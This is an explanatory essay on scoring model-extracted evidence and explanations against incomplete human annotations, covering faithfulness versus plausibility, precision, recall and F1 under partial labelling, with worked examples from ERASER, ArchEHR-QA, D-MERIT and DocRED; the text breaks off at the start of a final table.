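# Evaluating model explanations without ground truth: false positives, false negatives and incomplete annotation

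## What is being scored when a model gives its evidence?

Language models often explain their answers with a citation, a highlighted sentence, a score for each word of the input or a few lines of reasoning. "Explanation" here means anything that a model or a separate tool offers as the reason for an output. Researchers mostly evaluate explanations by comparing them with passages that people marked in the same document. They report how many of the marked passages the model found and how much unmarked text it included. This comparison can be misleading because people rarely mark everything that supports an answer, and a model can point to the right passage without having used it.

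ArchEHR-QA, a benchmark from the US National Library of Medicine, pairs questions that people posted on a health forum with hospital discharge notes. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) print one pair in full in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course*. Someone who took their 59-year-old father to the emergency room asks why surgeons operated on his aortic aneurysm. The excerpt from the note has nine numbered sentences. Sentence 1 reports an emergency transfer for a ruptured aneurysm, sentence 2 describes the repair, and sentence 3 mentions that the patient's heart stopped twice during the operation. The rest concern recovery and wound care. Annotators labelled sentences 1 and 2 "essential", sentence 3 "supplementary" and the others not relevant. A sample system's answer cites sentences 1, 2 and 3.

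The benchmark's main score treats sentence 3 as a mistake because only essential sentences count as correct. Under a looser version, which also accepts supplementary sentences, the system has a perfect result. The clinician who wrote the model answer also cited sentence 3, as a sign of how necessary the surgery was, so the main score would penalize the clinician too. The strict reading has some merit, since a cardiac arrest during an operation can't be the reason for starting it, but sentence 3 does show the relative how grave the situation was.

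Whether supplementary sentences count as correct also affects scores over many cases. Soni and Demner-Fushman tested Llama 4, an open-weight model from Meta, on 100 cases. With their best prompt, 56.9% of the sentences it cited were correct if only essential sentences counted, and 79.1% if supplementary ones counted too. Counting the supplementary sentences also lowered the share of correct sentences that the same citations covered, from 47.6% to 35.9%, because there were more to find. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), a report by one of the entrants, says that the 2026 edition of the task has a separate part in which systems must pick the minimal set of supporting sentences. Presumably a sentence that supports the answer but adds nothing new then counts as an error by design.

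### Evidence for the answer and the model's own reasons

The labels in ArchEHR-QA concern the note and the question, not how a particular model reached its answer. Llama 4 may have used sentence 1, or it may have relied on what it learned in training about ruptured aneurysms and added the sentence numbers later. This is a real concern with the best-scoring prompt, because the citations came from a separate step after the answer was written.

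*Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues, 2020) uses a one-line film review, "A horror movie that lacks cohesion", to separate the words that drive a classifier's prediction from the words that justify the label. A classifier deciding whether the review is positive or negative can learn from many reviews to use the word "horror", because horror films tend to get poorer ratings than other genres. But no expert would mark "horror" as the reason this review is negative, because the words that justify the label are "lacks cohesion". Highlighting "horror" could therefore be an accurate report of what drove the classifier and still be useless as support for the label, while highlighting "lacks cohesion" supports the label but could be quite wrong about the classifier.

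For Pruthi and colleagues, evidence is information that lets a user quickly verify a prediction, such as the small patch of a large photograph that shows the hamster. Put more generally, evidence consists of the parts of an input that support an answer, whether or not the model relied on them. It belongs to the task, so people can mark it and a benchmark can compare a model's extractions with their marks. The model's reasons belong to the model, and here Pruthi and colleagues see no ground truth to compare against, ground truth being the full set of correct items as opposed to those that someone happened to mark. (They keep the word "explanation" for accounts of the model's reasons only. Usage varies.)

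An explanation can be scored on plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what people regard as good evidence, or on faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what actually produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that many researchers conflated the two, and gave an example where this could do harm. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation may then be worse than none.

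They also argued that human labels should not be used to test faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. People also mark what a model *should* have used. Suppose the film classifier relies on the word "horror" and an expert marked other words. A perfectly faithful highlight would then score zero when compared with the expert's marks.

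I'd expect few researchers to dispute the distinction today, and benchmark designers have built it in.

ERASER, a collection of seven datasets in which people marked supporting snippets, has separate metrics for plausibility and faithfulness. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) states that agreement with human marks measures plausibility and does not establish whether the model relied on the marked text. An online catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, sorts such comparisons by the source of the answer key. A key written by people tests plausibility, while one derived from the rule used to generate the data can test something closer to faithfulness, assuming that a model with accurate predictions has learned that rule.

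Reading the output more carefully does not show whether a citation is faithful. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) imagine a system that retrieves documents, answers "What is the capital of Germany?" with Berlin, and cites a document that says so. The output is the same whether the system took the answer from the document or produced it from what it learned in training and then found a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization.

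Telling the two apart requires an intervention test, which changes one part of the input and measures whether the output changes. Wallat and colleagues ran one on Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They took a short phrase from an answer, appended it to another document and asked again. The model now cited that document for the phrase in 57% of cases if it had previously rated the document relevant but not cited it, compared with 12% for random documents.

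Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller open model and added a control run that left the phrase out. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They pasted four words from this answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode instead, although the Ledger article was still available. Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of cited claims on three datasets built on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth built on web pages. These rates cannot be compared with the 57% because the model differs and Wallat and colleagues counted only the runs in which the old phrase reappeared.

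A citation that moves is good evidence that matching words can steer citations, but weaker evidence that the model ignored the Ledger article the first time. Wallat and colleagues concede that their test assumes the insertion does not change how the model reaches its answer, and they did not check this inside the model. Other tests of faithfulness also rely on assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

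### Counting hits and errors

Evidence for the answer is the easier target, and the usual way to score it comes from research on search engines. Every sentence of a document either is evidence or isn't, and the system either extracts it or doesn't, which gives four possible outcomes:

- A true positive (TP) is an extracted sentence that is evidence.
- A false positive (FP) is an extracted sentence that is not evidence.
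- A false negative (FN), or miss, is a sentence that is evidence and that the system did not extract.
- A true negative (TN) is a sentence that is not evidence and that the system left alone.

Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct. Recall is the share of correct items that the system extracted. F1 combines them into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

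If only essential sentences count as evidence in the hospital case, the system has two true positives, one false positive, no false negatives and six true negatives. Its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.8.

None of the three formulas includes true negatives, because counting them can make a useless system look good. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, does count them. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets*, a page from a textbook on search, explains that nearly everything in a typical collection is irrelevant, so a system that returns nothing is almost always right. F1 uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall because an ordinary average would score a system too highly for returning everything. Such a system has a recall of 1, so its ordinary average can't drop below 50%. If one document in 10,000 is relevant, its F1 is 0.02%.

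F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, which not every user does. The textbook's examples are web surfers, who want the first page of results to be relevant and don't care what else exists, and paralegals, who will wade through a lot of junk to avoid missing a document. A weighted version accommodates both:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Values of β above 1 favour recall and values below 1 favour precision.

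To apply the formulas, evaluators must also decide what counts as one item. ArchEHR-QA counts sentences, while Pruthi and colleagues count tokens (words or pieces of words). DeYoung and colleagues also report token scores, but add a more forgiving measure for whole passages. They divide the number of tokens two passages share by the number they cover together, and accept a match above 0.5. If an annotator marked a 10-token phrase and the model extracted a 16-token sentence containing it, the ratio is 0.625 and the extraction counts as a match. If the sentence had 25 tokens, the ratio would be 0.4 and the extraction would count as an error, even though it contains the same phrase.

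All these definitions require knowing which items are correct. A benchmark scores extractions only against its reference annotation, the evidence that human annotators marked. The annotation is incomplete if they missed any evidence. In a benchmark, a "true positive" is an extraction that matches a mark, and a "false negative" is a marked item that the system did not extract. An extraction that no annotator marked is an unmatched extraction. Benchmarks usually count it as a false positive, but no one knows whether it is wrong until someone judges it.

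### A document with 80 sentences

In an invented example, a document has 80 sentences, of which 20 are evidence for some answer. Annotators marked 10 of those 20 and no other sentences. The label frequency, the share of the true evidence that annotators marked, is therefore *c* = 10/20 = 0.5. System A extracts 12 sentences, of which 10 are true evidence and 5 are marked. System B extracts 24, of which 14 are true evidence and 7 are marked.

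| Number of sentences | System A | System B | Visible to the evaluator? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Extracted | 12 | 24 | Yes |
| Extracted and marked | 5 | 7 | Yes |
| Marked but not extracted | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Extracted but unmarked (unmatched extractions) | 7 | 17 | Yes |
| Unmatched extractions that are true evidence | 5 | 7 | No |
| Unmatched extractions that are wrong (false positives) | 2 | 10 | No |
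| All true evidence extracted (true positives) | 10 | 14 | No |
| All true evidence not extracted (false negatives) | 10 | 6 | No |
| Neither evidence nor extracted (true negatives) | 58 | 50 | No |

The example assumes that each system finds marked and unmarked evidence equally often. A finds 5 of the 10 marked sentences and 5 of the 10 unmarked ones, and B finds 7 of each. Real annotators may well mark the most obvious sentences, which a system would also find more easily. The marked sentences would then not be a fair sample of all the evidence.

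In practice, an evaluator sees only the counts that involve marks and the total that each system extracted. The evaluator can tell that B left 17 unmatched extractions and A left 7, but not that 10 of B's and 2 of A's are wrong. If B had instead found all 10 unmarked evidence sentences and made only 7 errors, every visible number in the table would be the same.

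## How much evidence do annotators leave unmarked?

In the invented document, annotators had marked half of the true evidence. For real datasets the label frequency is usually unknown, because measuring it requires a second, more thorough round of annotation. Where researchers have done this, the first annotators seem to have marked about 30% to 90% of the evidence found in the second round. The share was lowest for long articles that state the same result several times and highest for short texts. The second annotators may also have missed some evidence, so the true figures could be lower.

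Carelessness explains part of the gap. But annotators often stopped because they had already done what the instructions asked for.

### Enough evidence or all of it

DeYoung and colleagues, who built ERASER, call the marked snippets rationales. A rationale is sufficient if it contains enough evidence to justify the label, and comprehensive if it contains all the evidence for it. One damning sentence is sufficient to show that a film review is negative, but a comprehensive rationale would include every complaint.

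Every rationale in ERASER is supposed to be sufficient, but only some are comprehensive. DeYoung and colleagues regarded four of the seven datasets as more or less comprehensive from the start: FEVER (claims to check against source texts), MultiRC (reading comprehension), CoS-E (commonsense questions) and e-SNLI (pairs of sentences, where the second may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither). All four have short inputs, with dataset averages of 16 to 327 tokens. Even in these datasets, the instructions could exclude evidence. When neither relation held, e-SNLI's annotators could highlight words only in the second sentence, even if the first also contained evidence.

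The other three datasets have longer documents, and for these the team paid people to mark everything in part of the data. They covered the whole test set of Movie Reviews, and subsets of BoolQ (yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages) and Evidence Inference (questions about the results of clinical trials). For two of the datasets, the published counts allow a comparison between the original marks and the exhaustive ones:

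| Validation data | Share of text marked | Snippets per item | Tokens per snippet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evidence Inference, original | 1.38% | 1.3 | 40.3 |
| Evidence Inference, exhaustive | 4.47% | 5.0 | 35.2 |
| Movie Reviews, original | 7.45% | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| Movie Reviews, exhaustive | 19.10% | 11.8 | 12.8 |

Dividing the original share by the exhaustive one gives a label frequency of roughly 0.31 for the clinical trials and 0.39 for the film reviews. These estimates are rough because the exhaustive marks cover fewer documents (81 articles instead of 247, and 50 reviews instead of 150). In the film reviews, exhaustive annotation raised the number of snippets by about half and nearly doubled their length, so much of the extra evidence was probably the rest of a phrase that someone had already marked. In the trial articles, annotators found almost four times as many snippets per question,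 and these were slightly shorter than before, which shows that they had found new passages.

The likely reason is that trial reports tend to repeat their main result, giving it in the abstract, the results section and often the discussion. An annotator who only has to justify the answer can stop at the first mention and skip most of the article, which averages about 4,800 tokens.

Recall measures how much of all the evidence a system finds only when the rationales are comprehensive. When they are merely sufficient, it covers only the passages an annotator happened to choose, and DeYoung and colleagues warn that it then measures comprehensiveness "only noisily". For example, if the annotator marked a result in the abstract and the system extracted the same result from the results section, its recall is zero, although a reader would have everything needed to check the answer. Incomplete annotation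 can also inflate recall. If annotators marked the 10 most conspicuous of 20 evidence sentences, and the system finds 9 of those but only 1 of the others, its measured recall is 90% but its true recall is 50%.

Comprehensive annotation is expensive, which is presumably why the team collected it for only part of the data. The film reviews were fairly cheap to annotate, taking about five minutes each for people earning $8.50 an hour. The trial articles needed medical professionals, who spent an average of 31 minutes on each article at a cost of $13. At that rate, having one professional annotate each of the dataset's 2,411 articles would take about 1,250 hours and cost about $31,000.

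For BoolQ, DeYoung and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $1.50 per document. Each document took 21 minutes on average, so workers earned about $4.30 an hour. The team had not expected the task to take so long and say the low rate was unintended. People paid per document earn more per hour by stopping early, so low pay may well have also led workers to leave some evidence unmarked, though the team did not measure this.

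Search collections are too large for anyone to annotate in full. *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval* (Rassin, Fairstein et al., 2024) gives the example of MS MARCO, which has about a million queries and 8.8 million passages. Checking every passage for every query would take about 8.8 trillion judgments.

### Workers, instructions and the highlighting tool

Even for a single sentence, how much people mark depends on details that often go unreported. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, looked up how the seven ERASER datasets were created and found none for which they could find both the workers' qualifications and the detailed instructions.

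Chiang and Lee then ran their own experiments on Mechanical Turk, with 100 short texts from SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, and 100 questions from CoS-E. Three workers saw each item with its correct answer and marked the words that supported it. Chiang and Lee first compared workers by approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that clients had accepted. Among workers with a rate above 80%, about 17% of the CoS-E submissions contained no marks at all, although the instructions warned that the researchers would reject these. Among workers above 95%, the share was about 1.7%. Bad annotations still appeared at every approval level. Some workers marked only the first word or a random selection, and others skipped words that obviously mattered.

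For the next experiment, Chiang and Lee hand-picked reliable workers and gave them seven versions of the instructions. Four were loosely worded, asking for "words" or "parts" that "support" the sentiment or are "critical for predicting" it. Under these, workers marked between 29% and 38% of an SST-2 text, with no clear pattern. A fifth version told workers to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer, and they marked 21%. The last two combined a loose instruction with worked examples. Workers marked 36% when the examples highlighted single key words and 45% when they highlighted whole phrases, more than twice the share marked under the fifth version for the same sentences. The fifth version also led to the best agreement between workers on SST-2, while worked examples did not improve agreement.

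The choice of instructions could also change which explanation method looked best. Chiang and Lee trained a classifier on SST-2 and scored the importance of each word with five standard methods. For each text, they kept as many top-scoring words as people had marked on average, then measured agreement with the human marks using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Integrated Gradients estimates how much each word contributes by tracking the model's output from a blank input to the real one. It came first with 0.47 when annotators had followed the removal definition, but scored 0.34, behind two simpler gradient methods at 0.41, when they had followed whole-phrase examples. The classifier and its word scores were the same in both comparisons, though with only 100 texts, some of the difference could be noise.

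For *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) recruited 332 people to label the same ten film reviews as positive or negative and highlight their reasons. They tried six sets of instructions, two of them from earlier datasets. One set asked for "the most important" words and phrases and another for "ALL" of them. The researchers found no significant differences in how much people marked, although one would expect them to mark more when asked for "ALL". Depending on the instructions, the median participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words.

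That can be reconciled with the jump to 19% in ERASER's film reviews in a few ways. Sullivan and colleagues compared groups of only 18, and individuals varied so much that the study could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points. The reviews were also different. And DeYoung and colleagues hired two people by the hour and compared their marks on six trial documents with the team's own, which probably increased thoroughness more than a word in capitals did.

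The highlighting tool made a much bigger difference. When participants could drag the cursor across several words, the median was 14.2%. When they had to click each word separately, it fell to 5.7%, although they could still mark every word they wanted. It fell further, to 4.5%, when the instructions also asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases". One review contained the phrase "worst movie I have seen". All the participants in these three groups marked "worst", but 9 of the 18 who could drag marked the whole phrase, compared with 3 of the 18 who had to click. If a system extracted all five words, its token precision for that phrase would be 100% against an annotation of the whole phrase but 20% against an annotation of only "worst".

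Sullivan and colleagues also asked some participants for words that pointed *against* the label they had chosen. The median participant identified another 3.5% to 4.8% of the text. Sentiment annotators aren't usually asked for such words, so if a system extracts the one compliment in a negative review, that extraction will probably match no annotation.

### When annotators disagree

Sullivan and colleagues' participants agreed unanimously on whether a review was positive for six of the ten reviews, and almost unanimously for the rest. They agreed much less on which words to highlight, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Each review had a few words that nearly everyone marked and many that only some people marked.

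Datasets often have only two or three annotators per text. The researchers counted how often people marked each word under one set of instructions and correlated these counts with those under another. The correlations were between 0.91 and 0.95 with all 18 participants per group, but averaged between 0.56 and 0.65 with three chosen at random. A reference annotation from three people therefore depends a good deal on who they are.

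Annotators still leave evidence unmarked when they are asked to mark all of it. Two people were given this task for film reviews in ERASER, and DeYoung and colleagues compared each person's marks with the majority vote, reporting an average precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.99. If a majority of two means both, about 31% of the text that one annotator marked was unmarked by the other. Each annotator would then have found only about three-quarters of what the pair found together.

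Some of the disagreement comes from the task. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, studied two datasets of abusive posts on social media. In the English dataset, where three people annotated each post, alpha was 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlighted words. In the Brazilian dataset, where two experts annotated each comment, alpha was 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the highlighted words.

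One of Muscato and colleagues' examples is a post that insults people who welcome immigrants. Two annotators called it hate speech and the third called it merely offensive. Together they marked nine words, but only six were marked by at least two annotators. The usual practice of keeping only the words that a majority marked would discard "idiot", "refugees" and "culture". The researchers trained one classifier on the majority marks and another on the proportion of annotators who marked each word. The first extracted only the six majority words, and the second extracted all nine.

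| Words that count as correct | Majority-trained model: precision / recall | Proportion-trained model: precision / recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Marked by at least two annotators (6 words) | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.67 / 1.00 |
| Marked by any annotator (9 words) | 1.00 / 0.67 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Whether "idiot" counts as evidence in this post may depend on which label is right, and the annotators disagreed about the label as well as the word. An insult is better evidence that a post is offensive than that it is hate speech, and the only annotator who marked "idiot" was the one who labelled the post offensive. Given that label, it would be odd to call the word a mistake.

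People can also agree on a label for different reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) covers tasks in which annotators decide how two sentences relate and then explain their choice in words. Annotators who reasoned in the same way were likely to choose the same label, and this held more strongly than the reverse. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) gives an example of the same consideration leading to different labels. An annotator judged a claim once against a text and once against a picture. Both explanations were about whether the scene was in Colorado, but the annotator called the claim neutral in one case and a contradiction in the other. These are written explanations, but the same could easily happen with highlighted passages, since three people who agree that a review is negative may each have a different complaint in mind.

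Collecting marks from more people captures more of the evidence but also more mistakes. One way to separate the two is to have annotators check each other's work. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes VariErrNLI, a dataset in which four annotators wrote 1,933 pairs of labels and explanations for about 500 items. In a second round, each annotator judged whether each explanation, including their own, plausibly supported its label. An explanation looks like a real difference of opinion if the others accept it despite having chosen a different label, and it is probably an error if everyone rejects it, including the person who wrote it.

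Experts also disagree with one another. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) categorizes the disagreements that arose when several annotators marked the facts supporting the outcome of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Such disagreements are hard to settle from the marks alone, because the marks do not show how an annotator got from the facts to the outcome. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), which concerns the same court, legal experts with access to the whole case assessed passages that two automatic techniques had extracted. Their disagreement is with the techniques, so it does not show how much lawyers differ among themselves. The paper also lists errors in the reference labels of earlier datasets from the court.

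### What people find when they look again

Annotators can leave little evidence unmarked in short documents. DeYoung and colleagues annotated 24 documents from FEVER and compared the result with the existing marks. They report a precision of 93% and a recall of 86%. The original annotators had left out about 7% or about 15% of what the team marked, depending on which set served as the reference. But this comparison covers only evidence inside the document that came with each claim. The team could not have found evidence elsewhere in the collection, because they had also removed claims with support in more than one document.

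Rassin and colleagues built a dataset called D-MERIT to search for evidence across documents. They started from Wikipedia's list pages, such as one on camouflage designers of the First World War. For each person or thing on a list, they collected the articles that linked to it. GPT-4 then judged whether each article's introduction showed that the person or thing belonged on the list. The dataset has 1,196 queries and 60,333 relevant passages, with a median of 22 passages per query.

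To see what D-MERIT had missed, its creators applied pooling, a common way to annotate search collections, to 23 of the queries. They ran 12 retrieval systems, combined the top 20 results from each and had people judge any passage not already in D-MERIT. Pooling found 346 relevant passages, of which only 35 were new. D-MERIT already contained 990 for these queries, so pooling alone would have found about a third of the 1,025 relevant passages now known.

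The true share may be somewhat higher, since GPT-4 accepted too many passages. In a separate check, human raters rejected 141 of 650 passages that GPT-4 accepted, but disagreed with only 57 of its 650 rejections. The raters could see GPT-4's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree.

Rassin and colleagues then tested whether missing annotations put systems in the wrong order. They kept a single marked passage per query, as many retrieval datasets do, and ranked the 12 systems by the share of marked passages in their top 20 results. They compared this ranking with the one under the fuller annotation, using Kendall's τ:

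$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{\binom{n}{2}}, \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{1-\tau}{2}$$

Here *n* is the number of systems, *C* is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and *D* is the number in opposite orders. The error rate is the share of pairs in the wrong order.

| How they chose the one marked passage | τ | Error rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| At random | 0.936 | 3.2% |
| From the article with the most links to it | 0.696 | 15.1% |
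| The shortest passage | 0.696 | 15.1% |
| By running one of the retrieval systems | 0.616 | 19.2% |
| The longest passage | 0.545 | 22.8% |

Discarding all but one relevant passage did little harm to the ranking of retrieval methods when the remaining passage was picked at random. Dataset builders rarely pick at random, however. They often go down an existing system's results until they find a relevant passage, and this put about a fifth of the pairs of methods in the wrong order. The choice of system could greatly change a method's rank. QLD, which matches words like the older BM25, ranked first among the methods other than BM25 when the passages came from BM25's results. It ranked last when they came from DPR, which compares learned representations of the texts.

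More annotation lowered the error rate, but the amount needed depended on how much the systems differed. For pairs with a very clear difference (p < 0.01), marking about 20% of the relevant passages brought the error rate down to roughly 10%. For pairs with no significant difference, reaching that rate required marking nearly all the relevant passages.

If the same holds for evidence within a document, a low label frequency harms rankings less than a biased choice of what to mark. Human annotators are unlikely to choose at random. Rassin and colleagues suspect that people prefer short passages, and annotators probably also favor the early passages in a long article. Even if the ranking is correct, the scores themselves may be wrong.

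A second look can also show that the existing labels are wrong. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (Hands, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained to find the pathology reports that matter to Kentucky's cancer registry. Its labels apply to whole documents rather than extracted evidence, but false positives and false negatives are counted in the same way. On about 418,000 reports held out of training, the classifier made 25,448 false positives and 478 false negatives. The researchers read 30 of each.

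Nine of the 30 false positives contained clearly reportable language, such as "Ovary positive for malignancy", so the classifier was right and the label was wrong. The researchers found no reportable finding in 26 of the 30 false negatives, and many of those reports explicitly ruled out cancer. Most of the apparent misses in this sample were therefore labeling errors too. Both samples are small, and the false positives were drawn in equal numbers from three parts of the data, so 9 in 30 is not an estimate for all 25,448 false positives.

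A more careful review covered 600 reports, half of them labelled "reportable". Two specialists judged each report independently, and a third settled any conflicts. They overturned 62 of the 300 reportable labels but only 1 of the 300 others. This is the opposite of what happens when annotators look for just enough evidence, and the instructions probably explain it. A single specialist had originally sorted the reports quickly, with priority on not missing any cancer, and so included too many. The classifier had learned to do the same. It labelled 61 of those 62 reports reportable, and all 61 counted as true positives under the original labels.

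## Why can missed evidence be scored when extra evidence cannot?

If annotators marked a sentence as evidence, the system should have extracted it. Evaluators count true positives and false negatives from the marked sentences, so these counts are as reliable as the marks. False positives and true negatives are among the unmarked sentences, which nobody has judged one by one. When a system extracts an unmarked sentence, the evaluator therefore can't tell whether the extraction is wrong.

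The marks don't show every miss either. In the invented 80-sentence document, System A missed 10 evidence sentences, and the evaluator sees only 5 of them. This may not distort the recall estimate much, because recall is the share of the evidence that the system found, and the marked sentences can serve as a sample of the evidence. Precision is the share of the system's extractions that are correct. To estimate it the same way, the evaluator would need a sample of extractions, each judged correct or incorrect, but the marks can only show that an extraction is correct.

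Machine-learning researchers call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) uses medical records as an example. A record lists the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but usually not those that the patient doesn't have. Many people with diabetes are undiagnosed, and a program that flags one of them as diabetic is right even though nothing in the record confirms it. The closed-world assumption treats everything absent from the record as false. Bekker and Davis call it naive, but popular because it lets people use standard methods. A benchmark that counts every unmatched extraction as a false positive relies on the same assumption.

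### If annotators marked at random

Suppose that annotators mark each piece of evidence with the same probability *c*, whatever the sentence looks like and whatever a system extracts. This assumption goes by the name "selected completely at random", and most methods in the field depend on it. Let a document contain *E* evidence sentences, and let a system extract *k* sentences, of which *TP* are evidence. On average, the annotators will have marked *cE* of the evidence sentences and *cTP* of the correct extractions, which gives

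$$R_{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{c\,TP}{c\,E} = R, \qquad P_{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{c\,TP}{k} = c\,P$$

Incomplete marking shrinks the numerator and denominator of recall by the same factor, so *c* cancels. It shrinks only the numerator of precision, because the denominator is the number of sentences the system extracted, which doesn't depend on the annotators.

With *c* = 0.5, the two systems from the invented document score as follows:

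| | System A, true | System A, measured | System B, true | System B, measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Precision | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| F1 | 0.625 | 0.455 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

The measured recall equals the true recall only because the example has no sampling noise. If annotators marked a random 10 of the 20 evidence sentences, A's measured recall would typically be about 0.1 above or below 0.50. Over a few hundred documents, these errors would mostly cancel out, but the error in precision would remain because it is always in the same direction.

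Measured recall still puts B ahead, and measured precision still puts A ahead. The order changes only for F1, where B's narrow lead becomes a clear deficit. Substituting the measured counts into the formula for F1 shows why:

$$F_{1,\text{measured}} \approx \frac{2c\,TP}{k + c\,E} = \frac{2\,TP}{k/c + E}$$

This is the F1 that the system would get from complete annotation if it had extracted 1/*c* times as many sentences without finding any more evidence. With *c* = 0.5, A's 12 extractions count as 24 and B's 24 count as 48, which lowers B's F1 more. The two systems tie at *c* = 0.9, so B falls behind when annotators leave more than a tenth of the evidence unmarked. B's true lead is tiny, however, and a larger one would hold at a lower *c*.

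By the same algebra, measured F1 under random marking ranks any set of systems as the true F<sub>β</sub> would with β² = *c*. For *c* = 0.5, β is about 0.71, and for the clinical-trial articles in ERASER, where *c* was roughly 0.31, it would be about 0.56. Reporting F1 to weight precision and recall equally therefore favours precision in practice, and so favours systems that extract little. An evaluator who knew *c* could restore the intended ranking by measuring F<sub>β</sub> with β² = 1/*c*.

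Bekker and Davis describe an alternative that doesn't require *c*. It divides the square of the measured recall by the share of all items that the system extracted. Under random marking, the result is proportional to true precision times true recall. System A scores 0.25/0.15 = 1.67 and B scores 0.49/0.30 = 1.63, and complete annotation would give the same values. But A scores higher even though B has the higher true F1, so the criterion can't replace F1 when two systems are close.

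Researchers who develop methods for such data usually avoid the problem when testing those methods. Saunders and Freitas (2022), in *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers*, reviewed 51 papers. In 42 of them, the researchers started with fully labelled datasets, hid some of the positive labels during training and kept all the labels for testing. Of the 37 papers that reported F1, five used only data with genuinely unknown labels, and none of the five mentioned that the result was an estimate that depended on random marking. Even random marking would not have made F1 accurate, as Systems A and B show.

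### If annotators mark the obvious evidence

When annotators favour conspicuous passages, measured recall can be too high, as an earlier example showed, and the correction for precision also becomes unreliable. Suppose again that annotators mark only the 10 most obvious of 20 evidence sentences. A system extracts 15 sentences, including 9 of the obvious ones and 3 of the 10 subtle ones. Its measured recall is 9/10 = 0.90, but its true recall is 12/20 = 0.60. Its measured precision is 9/15 = 0.60, and its true precision is 12/15 = 0.80. An evaluator who knew that *c* was 0.5 and divided the measured precision by it would get 1.2, but precision cannot exceed 1.

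Two equations hold however the annotators choose what to mark. Let *c<sub>s</sub>* be the share of the system's correct extractions that carry a mark. Then

$$P_{\text{measured}} = c_s\,P, \qquad R_{\text{measured}} = \frac{c_s}{c}\,R$$

Random marking makes *c<sub>s</sub>* roughly equal to *c*. In this example, *c<sub>s</sub>* is 9/12 = 0.75, which inflates recall by half. Because *c<sub>s</sub>* varies between systems, biased marks can also rank systems wrongly on recall. A system that found 5 of the obvious sentences and all 10 subtle ones would have a measured recall of 0.50 and a true recall of 0.75. It would score much lower than the other system despite finding more evidence.

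Bekker and Davis discuss a bias that fits this case, in which a positive item is less likely to be labeled the more it resembles a negative one. For example, diseases with few symptoms are harder to diagnose. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) describes a similar bias as common in real applications. To simulate it, the researchers made a near-certain positive about 1.8 times as likely to be labeled as an item with a 50% chance of being positive.

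If an evaluator knew how likely annotators were to mark each sentence, weighting could correct the measured recall. Suppose annotators mark 80% of the obvious sentences and 20% of the subtle ones. The system that finds 9 obvious and 3 subtle sentences would have a measured recall of about 0.78. If each marked sentence is weighted by the inverse of its chance of being marked, an obvious one counts 1.25 times and a subtle one 5 times, and recall averages 0.60, the correct value. But the estimate would then depend heavily on the two subtle sentences that annotators happened to mark. If they mark none of the subtle sentences, weighting cannot correct the estimate.

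DocRED, a dataset of Wikipedia articles, shows how large the effect can be with real marks. The task is to extract relations between the people, places and other entities in an article. Precision and recall work the same way for these relations as for evidence for an answer. Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, explain that software first proposed relations, mostly from the public knowledge base Wikidata. Annotators were then supposed to delete the wrong ones and add any missing ones. In a sample of 96 articles, they kept 1,167 proposals and added only 47 relations. Two experts then checked every pair of entities in these articles, which took about half an hour per article, and brought the total to 3,308 relations.

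The label frequency was therefore 1,214/3,308, or about 0.37. It was higher for relation types common on Wikidata (0.42) than for the rest (0.32). Huang and colleagues scored five models on both sets of marks. The last column of the table is *c<sub>s</sub>*, the measured precision divided by the precision after relabelling.

| Model | Original marks: P / R / F1 (%) | Relabelled: P / R / F1 (%) | Share of correct extractions marked originally |
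|---|---:|---:|---:|
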